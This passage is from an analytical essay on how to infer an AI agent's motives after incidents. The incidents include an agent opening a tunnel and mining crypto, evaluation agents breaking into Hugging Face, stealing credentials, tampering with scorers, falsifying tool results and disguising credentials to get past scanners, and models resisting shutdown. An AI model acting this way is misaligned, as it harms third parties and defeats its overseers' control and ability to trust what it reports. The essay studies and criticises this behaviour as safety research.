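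What someone intended also depends on which alternatives their action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone choosing between two jobs with the same pay. One would impress his girlfriend and the other would please his parents, and he takes the first. Compared with having no job, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with the other job, he intended only to impress her. Similarly, if a permitted package mirror had the file, wanting the file would explain why the agent acted at all, but not why it used a tunnel. The investigator would then have to ask what the tunnel offered that the mirror didn't. The tunnel might have been faster or more private, or the agent might not have known about the mirror.

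Intent depends on what the agent believed as well as what was true. In an old philosophical example that both papers use, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him in that way. Similarly, Mythos 5 apparently took real developers for part of its test, so it may have intended to deceive them without intending to deceive anyone outside the test.

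A transcript can help show what an agent believed. If the agent had read nothing about its sandbox being monitored, it is less likely to have aimed to escape that monitoring. It could still have had that aim, because a model may know from its training text that companies monitor such systems.

### ROME's "instrumental side effects"

Alibaba's engineers wrote in *Let It Flow* that the tunnel and the mining emerged as "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization". In AI safety research, an instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. The phrase therefore combines two categories that this definition separates. The tunnel was a means if the agent chose it for what it would bring about, and a side effect if it merely came about while the agent was doing something else.

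One way to make sense of the phrase is to apply "side effect" to training and "instrumental" to the agent's actions within an episode. Training rewarded completed tasks, and a tendency to open tunnels may have developed as a side effect. An agent with this tendency could still have opened a tunnel as a means to some end. The words "under RL optimization" give this reading some support. But the engineers don't show what the tunnel was for in that episode, which they would need to do to justify "instrumental".

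The two words could also describe different results of one action. The agent might have used the tunnel to get a file, with the loss of supervision as a side effect. The engineers point out that such a tunnel can weaken the operator's control. This is a good reason to take the tunnel seriously, but it could weaken control just as much if the agent had wanted only a file.

The engineers may have meant only that these things happened while the agent was using tools. In that case, "instrumental" does not describe a motive, and "side effects" is a strange term for the mining. A processor gives off heat as a side effect of running, but a mining program needs its own command, even if the agent wrote that command out of habit.

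The task required neither the tunnel nor the mining, but this doesn't settle whether they were means to a goal. An unnecessary step can still be a means, as when someone takes a taxi for a distance they could have walked. If the tunnel and the mining did nothing for the task, "instrumental" has to refer to some other goal, and the engineers don't name one. A familiar candidate is acquiring resources, which would be useful for almost any goal. The mining would fit that explanation better if the agent had tried to spend the proceeds, but the paper does not report where the earnings went or what the tunnel carried. The published evidence supports calling the actions unrequested and harmful, but it does not show whether they were means or side effects.

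### Whether passing the test would be enough

Suppose the engineers ran the experiment, and the agent opened the tunnel only when the file was missing. Philosophers would still disagree about whether the agent intended to get the file.

Daniel Dennett argued that people attribute beliefs and goals to a system because doing so predicts its behaviour, an approach he called the intentional stance. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, if one takes Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of treating a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one. This answers the objection that such talk is merely convenient and that an AI system is really just a mechanism. The argument is strongest where the prediction covers new situations. Someone who thinks the agent wants the file can predict that it will look for another route if the tunnel fails and stop looking once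 the file arrives, whereas an account based on separate habits would need a new habit for each obstacle.

An obvious objection is that this standard is too easy to meet. A thermostat stops heating once a room is warm, so by the behavioural test it heats the room in order to make it warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition could apply to a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. A follower of Dennett could add that attributing a goal to a thermostat doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from its wiring diagram.

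Other philosophers say that an agent intended an action only if it contained a representation of the goal that helped cause its choice. The best argument for this requirement is that two systems can behave alike in every tested situation and still behave differently in the next one. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that was trained to summarise loan applications. It earned rewards for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. The model might have been planning to conceal its bias, or it might have acquired a reflex to write harsher summaries for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely in such a narrow setting, but the summaries alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

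*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have genuine intentionality. It considers the theory that a model's words refer to things in the world because the model's internal states correspond to those things. Even if the theory is right, it doesn't show that the model uses the correspondence intentionally. The word "file" in a transcript could therefore refer to a real file even if that file was not the agent's goal.

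Requiring evidence of how a model represents a goal is reasonable if the aim is to predict what the model will do in very different conditions, but it is a lot to ask of an incident report. Investigators of human conduct regularly establish intent without knowing how the brain represents a goal. However, they have more experience with people than with language models, and people are more like each other internally than they are like a language model.

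The sceptics question the evidence rather than the philosophy. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with human ones) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and her trainers took this as a new phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting his signs.

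Summerfield and colleagues at AISI argue that scheming research has repeated several of these mistakes. It relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and describes results in terms of what models want or understand. One study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, though they might just have been bad. A model can also play many roles, as an actor can. Playing a gangster convincingly doesn't show that an actor has criminal desires or predict how he will behave off stage.

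Much of this applies to the ROME paper, which lacks a control comparison. The engineers also write that the agent was "quietly" diverting processors to mining. Any mining program is quiet unless it is designed to alert anyone, so the word suggests stealth without showing that the agent intended it.

The comparison with an actor is less convincing for a real incident, because an agent playing a hacker on a live network can open a real tunnel, whereas an actor playing a thief doesn't steal anything. If the agent's role includes getting the file, that aim may predict what it does for the rest of the episode, but may predict nothing about the next episode, in which the same model has a different role. Investigators should therefore attribute an intention to the agent in a particular episode, and make claims about the model only after seeing the same pattern across many episodes.

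Summerfield and colleagues do not claim that scheming is impossible, and they accept that agents already form intermediate goals that nobody gave them, such as downloading a software library to solve a coding problem. They ask that claims of scheming be tested against a comparison that could have shown them to be wrong. Dennett's standard, applied with these controls, seems the most workable for an investigator. Under it, "The agent opened the tunnel for the file" would be a prediction about what the agent would have done if the file had already been there.

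### What the law can ask of a developer

Criminal law, as *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) describes it, treats intentional harm as the worst, followed by harm done knowingly, then recklessly, then negligently. Roughly, a developer would intend a break-in if it wanted one, and would act knowingly if it was practically certain that one would follow. It would be reckless if it recognised a serious risk and went ahead without good reason, and negligent if it missed a risk that a careful developer would have noticed.

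Legal intent can also be broader than the counterfactual test. Under the doctrine of indirect intent, a person may count as intending a side effect that was almost certain to follow. In this sense, someone who bombs a plane to collect insurance on it also intends the deaths of the people on board, even if he would have preferred them to survive. By the same reasoning, Bob might have intended to destroy Alice's car.

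*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) asks whose mental state a court should examine when a person has left a decision to an AI system. The developer's mental state is much easier to investigate, because the records that show what the developer could have foreseen also bear on what its staff knew. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes using the training objective as evidence too. A reward designed for a forbidden purpose would suggest specific intent, while a broad goal that foreseeably leads to harm would suggest recklessness or negligence.

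Existing computer-crime law does not fit these incidents well. The main offence in the UK's Computer Misuse Act requires a person to act "with intent to secure access", as HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* therefore identifies a possible gap in the law where a company recklessly or negligently releases a system that causes harm. Sokhansanj's *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026) makes the more general point that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

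One provision of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers intentional unauthorised access that recklessly causes damage. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think a company could face liability under it if it deliberately disabled a model's safeguards and left the model connected to outside networks. A prosecutor would still have to show that somebody intended the unauthorised access. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026) reports that some legal experts expect criminal investigations to face an extremely high burden, partly because there is no evidence that the companies designed their models to hack into other networks.

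What the developer intended or foresaw doesn't settle what the model intended. A developer could be reckless about a tunnel that its agent opened out of habit. An agent could also choose a break-in as a means to its goal when no careful developer would have foreseen it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing the designer's indirect intent to the system. This might help a court apply a law that requires intent, but it would not tell an investigator whether the agent opened the tunnel for the file.

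## What reasoning text and repeated experiments reveal about motive

An investigator who wants to know why an agent opened a tunnel will usually start with what the agent wrote beforehand. Suppose the transcript contains the sentence "The data file is missing, and a tunnel would let me fetch it", followed by the command. To conclude that the agent opened the tunnel for the file, the investigator has to accept four premises:

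1. The transcript contains a reason for the action.
2. The transcript preserves what the model wrote.
3. The written reason helped to produce the action.
4. The investigator has understood the text correctly.

### Whether there is a reason, and whether it is genuine

Alibaba's engineers quote none of ROME's reasoning, so nobody outside the company knows whether the agent gave a reason for the tunnel.

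The Hugging Face transcripts contain plenty of reasoning but often no clear plan. METR found that many agents could not explain how breaking into Hugging Face would help them, and acted in the broad hope of finding something interesting. The agent that first ran a command on a Hugging Face server had reasoned that it might find hidden logs from earlier agents with the same task. It added that even logs of failed attempts could contain new ideas, that it had a large budget, and that it could help others. An investigator could find three motives in that passage, or decide that the agent was only exploring.

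The reasoning seems to be what the models wrote. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and although agents falsified some tool results, METR found none that planned to doctor their own reasoning. This is odd, because a scorer that read the whole transcript would have seen both. One agent doubted that anyone logged its thoughts. OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought, and METR suggests that the agents may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading their reasoning. This helps an investigator, because an agent that doesn't expect its reasoning to be read has less reason to make it look good.

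### Whether the reason produced the action

A model can write down a reason that had little to do with its choice. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%, so someone reading the reasoning would usually have missed the real cause of the answer.

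A second experiment in the same paper resembles what happened in training at OpenAI. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a model for giving the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

These results don't carry over directly to an agent that spends days breaking into servers. A model can adopt a hinted answer without writing anything about it, but it would struggle to plan a long attack without writing out its reasoning. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of experiment with harder problems. The models could no longer misbehave without working through the steps in writing, where a monitor could see them.

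The Hugging Face transcripts should therefore be good evidence of how the agents planned their steps. They are weaker evidence of why an agent preferred one goal to another, since making that choice may take no more written reasoning than picking a hinted answer. The transcripts are especially likely to omit the effects of training. If training had rewarded an agent for probing its surroundings, it might probe for that reason and write only that it needed more information. That would describe its plan correctly but not explain why it tended to make such plans.

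One way to test a stated reason is to see whether the agent's actions change when its reasoning does. An agent in the Hugging Face case had invented the scripts that reported on the scorer after an agent submitted its answer. It planned to leave a more ambitious script that would also interfere with the scoring. Shortly before submitting, it reconsidered. According to METR, it thought the flag it had computed was over 90% likely to be right, and that interfering would help in less than 5% of cases but might ruin its result in more than 20%. It then deleted the script. This change of plan would be surprising if the reasoning only justified a choice the agent had already made.

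Later investigators may learn less from reasoning text. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its newer model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

### Whether the investigator has understood the text

The agents wrote in fragments and used private terms. "Poisoned", for example, meant that an agent's transcript already contained the computed flag, which the agent thought would disqualify it. METR marks the parts of its paraphrases it was unsure about, and some of these affect how the motive is interpreted.

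One agent learned to intercept commands on their way to its container and wrote that it might now be able to pass. METR's best guess is that it meant to redirect its own submission so that the correct flag came back, but it may have meant to intercept the scorer's commands instead. Either way it wanted to cheat, so its general aim is clearer than its plan. METR found another agent's reasoning about faking a legitimate success so unclear that it declined to publish even a paraphrase. AI models did most of the reading, and their errors are a further source of uncertainty.

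### Why the agents joined the attack

More agents joined the attack between about 08:00 and 09:00 UTC on July 11 than in any other hour. METR had AI analysts read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined in that hour and tag the reasons each agent gave. An agent could receive several tags.

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The scorer: its source code, information about it or access to it | 97 |
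| Solutions, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The agents received nearly four tags each on average. At least 86 agents must have had both of the two most common tags, so the tag counts can't show which of those reasons mattered more. The analysts therefore also chose a primary motive for each agent. The primary motive was understanding the scorer or getting its source code for around 60% of agents, and finding solutions or other agents' transcripts for roughly 30%.

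METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and thinks the two main motives were often hard to separate. An agent might want another agent's transcript to copy its solution or to learn how the scorer had treated it. If a third of the agents in the smaller group actually wanted transcripts for clues about the scorer, the split would be 70 to 20.

The 100 agents are also only about a seventh of those that took part, and they all joined within an hour. The 97 tags are not independent pieces of evidence, because the agents had read the same message board.

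According to OpenAI, the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online, and attacked Hugging Face to find or steal them. METR, however, concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding the scorer rather than stealing answers. Neither report explains the difference.

METR's reading is more plausible because the agents could already compute the flag for any task. A stolen answer key would have given them little, but information about the scorer could help them make the flag look honestly earned.

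Some evidence also supports OpenAI's reading. On July 8, agents asked on the message board for public material on Hugging Face about OpenAI's evaluation exercises. OpenAI also reports that they later downloaded a private 16-megabyte archive and a 731-megabyte file connected with CyberGym, a benchmark similar to ExploitGym. Those files might have interested an agent looking for either solutions or clues about scoring. The two accounts may partly describe different times, because METR's figures come from the third day of activity on the board. For the agents that joined at the peak, METR's account seems more accurate.

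The difference matters for prevention. If the agents wanted solutions, removing solutions from sites they could reach would reduce the temptation. If they wanted to understand the scorer, OpenAI could have removed much of their motive by telling them that it checked only the flag. They would then probably have submitted their computed flags and stopped. Hugging Face would not have been harmed, but the evaluation would no longer have measured hacking skill.

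### What the agents knew, and what they tried to hide

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," referring to Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged the limit but went ahead because its task was impossible and its peers were already doing it. METR saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. Mythos 5, by contrast, apparently believed that the developers it deceived were part of its test.

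METR based this finding on classifiers run over only 10 to 30 transcripts. If none of those agents thought the attack was permitted, the true share that did could still be as high as 26% with 10 transcripts or 10% with 30, so the result supports "often" but not "always".

A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another had the access to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided against it, but continued to use stolen credentials. A third found email credentials in the outside sandbox and considered emailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent, another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent complied.

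The agent that cast the veto used the name 38148C. An agent with the same name had found the working Hugging Face credentials and devised the first successful attack on the company's servers. The agent seems to have objected to one method while accepting a much more harmful one. METR found that ethical doubts rarely limited what agents did.

The agents also wrote about avoiding detection, mostly detection by software. When a scanner rejected a file because it contained a credential, an agent planned to disguise the credential. Another looked for internet connections that Hugging Face's automatic checks might mistake for home connections. In the examples METR saw, agents dealt with whatever check blocked their next step and showed little sign of a longer plan to hide evidence.

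Reasoning about hiding from people was rare and weak. The clearest examples were misleading descriptions attached to malicious files or changes. One agent also chose a stolen credential from an established-looking account because a request from that account for a restricted dataset would be more likely to succeed. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders.

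Some passages could fit either category. One agent wanted code that would look "less suspicious", which might suggest it had a human reader in mind. From the context, METR's AI analyst thought the agent was worried that a website would automatically reject the content.

METR is cautious about the whole finding. It searched for deception on each of its three visits, but isn't confident it would have caught more sophisticated concealment or strong examples that occurred only a few times. It did not have time to read much of the final analysis on automated checks, so its examples come from the earlier set of about 285 transcripts.

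The finding may also be due more to the obstacles the agents faced than to the agents themselves. Scanners and connection checks repeatedly stopped them, while people rarely did until Hugging Face cut off their access. An agent has little reason to write about deceiving a person who isn't in its way. These transcripts therefore can't show how the agents would have treated a staff member who noticed them early and asked what they were doing.

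### Changing one feature and running the episode again

Sometimes events in an episode test an agent's motive by accident. The agent that coordinated much of the work on the board hoped that Hugging Face's infrastructure might also serve the ExploitGym targets, which would let agents replace the targets with easier versions. It assigned agents to look for a connection. They found none, and the coordinator then seemed to lose interest in the attack, as one would expect if the targets were its main reason for taking part. But METR points out that the coordinator's transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

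An investigator can test a suspected motive with a counterfactual rerun. The investigator restores the sandbox and the transcript to a point before the action, changes one feature, and lets the model continue. Because an agent's behavior usually varies between runs, the investigator does this many times both with and without the change, then compares how often the action occurs.

The number of runs needed depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose an agent opens a tunnel in 4% of runs, and supplying the missing file reduces this to 1%. With 100 runs of each version, the investigator would expect four tunnels without the file and one with it, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000 runs of each, they would expect 40 and 10, and the difference would be clear.

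Google DeepMind's 2025 *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* is a good example of the method. The research group Palisade had reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial experiments. The model might have been trying to preserve itself or only to finish its work.

Google DeepMind's researchers tested this mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request maths problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut the machine down. To obey, the model had to make that request anyway and lose the chance to submit. The researchers counted it as compliant only if it made the request immediately, so looking at a file first counted as a failure. They ran each version 1,000 times.

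| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions, with no advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions mention a possible shutdown and tell the model to allow it | 84% |
| Instructions make clear that allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same priority, but the model is told it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model submits its answers | 100% |

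Wanting to finish the task explains the model's resistance much better than wanting to preserve itself. If self-preservation had been the main motive, the model should have resisted after finishing the task too, and the threat of replacement should have made resistance more likely, but neither happened. Whenever the model failed to comply in the version with the 84% rate, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to complete the task or at least save its progress. The researchers used that stated reason to choose what to change in the reruns, and the results supported it.

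The same revised instructions also removed resistance in o3 and the smaller o4-mini, over 500 runs each. A model that complies in all of 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or up to about 0.6% if it was tested in only 500. Google DeepMind does not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but argues that instructions have such a strong effect here that the experiment can't measure one.

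The model may also have suspected that the threat was not real. In 33% of the non-compliant episodes under the original instructions (roughly 307 of 930), it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. It did so in 89% of the non-compliant episodes in which it had been told to allow a shutdown (roughly 142 of 160). The researchers do not give the rate for compliant episodes, so these figures can't show whether suspicion made the model resist.

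A commenter on the study objected to the explanation that the instructions were ambiguous. The commenter argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish a task is reasoning exactly as safety researchers had feared, and that a clear instruction merely outweighs that reasoning. One of the researchers replied that reasoning about one task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment gives no additional evidence for such a tendency. The two largely agree about why the model resisted but disagree about how reassuring that is, which depends on whether clear instructions will keep working in more capable models.

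### How far a rerun's result extends

The results of Palisade's follow-up depended on how the instructions were worded. Palisade told models that allowing a shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter instructions mostly reduced resistance but did not end it, and resistance from xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93% to 97%. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's instructions in its own environment, they worked less well than DeepMind's instructions.

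A larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Behaviour varied greatly between models and also depended on the instruction's clarity and position. To the researchers' surprise, the models were consistently less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. An investigator who tests only one wording in one position could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about motive, and should repeat the test with several wordings and positions.

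Similar behaviour can also have different causes in different settings. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes research by a Google DeepMind team in which scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing once the prompts stopped emphasising the model's goal. A team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz also left out such language, but found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with that model. Removing the emphasis on a goal may therefore greatly reduce scheming for self-preservation but have little effect on sabotage to protect other models.

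In the Hugging Face case, the agents often helped one another without any benefit to their own tasks, so a rerun that removed an agent's incentive to pass its task might not end its cooperation with the others.

### Reruns that could test the Hugging Face agents' motives

Reruns could help settle the disagreement between METR and OpenAI. In one version, the investigator would truthfully tell the agents that the scorer checked only the flag. If the agents then showed no interest in Hugging Face, that would support METR's explanation. In another, the investigator would put other agents' solutions in the sandbox without changing the agents' beliefs about the scorer. If they showed no interest in Hugging Face in that version, that would support OpenAI's explanation. Each agent might have had both motives, so a third version should make both changes.

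METR could not run these tests on the research model responsible for most of the intrusion, because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers. METR did have access to GPT-5.6 Sol and 122 of its transcripts, so it could in principle have restarted some of those agents just before they joined the attack. Its list of main methods does not include such an experiment, and the results might not have applied to the research model.

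OpenAI later ran its own test with a product's system prompt and surrounding software, and found a large drop in attacks. The test was not designed to distinguish between motives, and the drop would be expected whether the agents wanted solutions, information about the scorer or something else. OpenAI also describes the product inconsistently, calling it ChatGPT in one passage and Codex, its programming agent, in another.

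On July 28, 2026, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate an agent's propensities, or general tendencies, after an incident. The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed the terms of METR's investigation at OpenAI. Six of the seven questions METR investigated there have close counterparts in the proposal, covering the models, instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration involved. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.

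METR lists other topics from the proposal that the investigation left out: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected. Transcripts of one incident can hardly settle what the agents would have done in other circumstances, so reruns would be particularly useful for that question.

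Repeated experiments would also be difficult to carry out. About 1,200 agents were changing the message board as they worked. An investigator could give one agent a frozen copy, but its questions would then go unanswered and it might behave differently. Running all the agents again would keep the interaction, but the agents in each run would influence one another, so ten reruns would provide closer to ten independent results than 12,000.

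The investigator would also need a replica of Hugging Face, because it would be irresponsible to let the agents attack the real company again. If the agents noticed flaws in the replica, they might treat the attack as part of the test, which the original agents apparently did not do.

Even an ideal set of reruns gives only a probability for the original episode. Suppose an agent opens a tunnel in 40% of reruns when a file is missing and in 10% when the file is present. If supplying the file never causes the agent to open a tunnel, then 30 of every 40 tunnels opened without the file depended on its absence, and there is a 75% chance that the original tunnel did too. More reruns would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't move it towards certainty, because the original tunnel might have been one of the other ten.

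### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They can train a probe, a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in the activations, such as one that accompanies deception. They can also steer the model by strengthening or weakening a pattern, then observe whether it acts differently. Steering is a kind of counterfactual rerun that leaves the prompt unchanged. It could therefore avoid a problem that arises when researchers supply a missing file and, in doing so, also remove the error message that may have triggered a habit.

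In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether such methods could help uncover a goal. They trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score AI answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, failed. The successful teams also searched the training data, so their success doesn't show that activations alone would have been enough.

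Motives are harder to identify in a real incident, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Smith and colleagues raise this problem for deception detectors, which researchers can't test properly without reliable examples of deception. An investigator would likewise need examples of both motives to train a probe to distinguish agents that wanted solutions from agents that wanted information about the scorer. If these came from METR's tags, the probe would learn to reproduce judgements based on the reasoning text, including any mistakes. Reruns might supply better examples, because they would show which agents changed course when one of the motives no longer applied.

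METR could not examine the research model's activations. OpenAI's staff may still be able to, because the company has kept the model's weights in restricted storage. They could run the saved transcripts through the model to recompute most of the activations from the incident, without giving it tools or letting it act.
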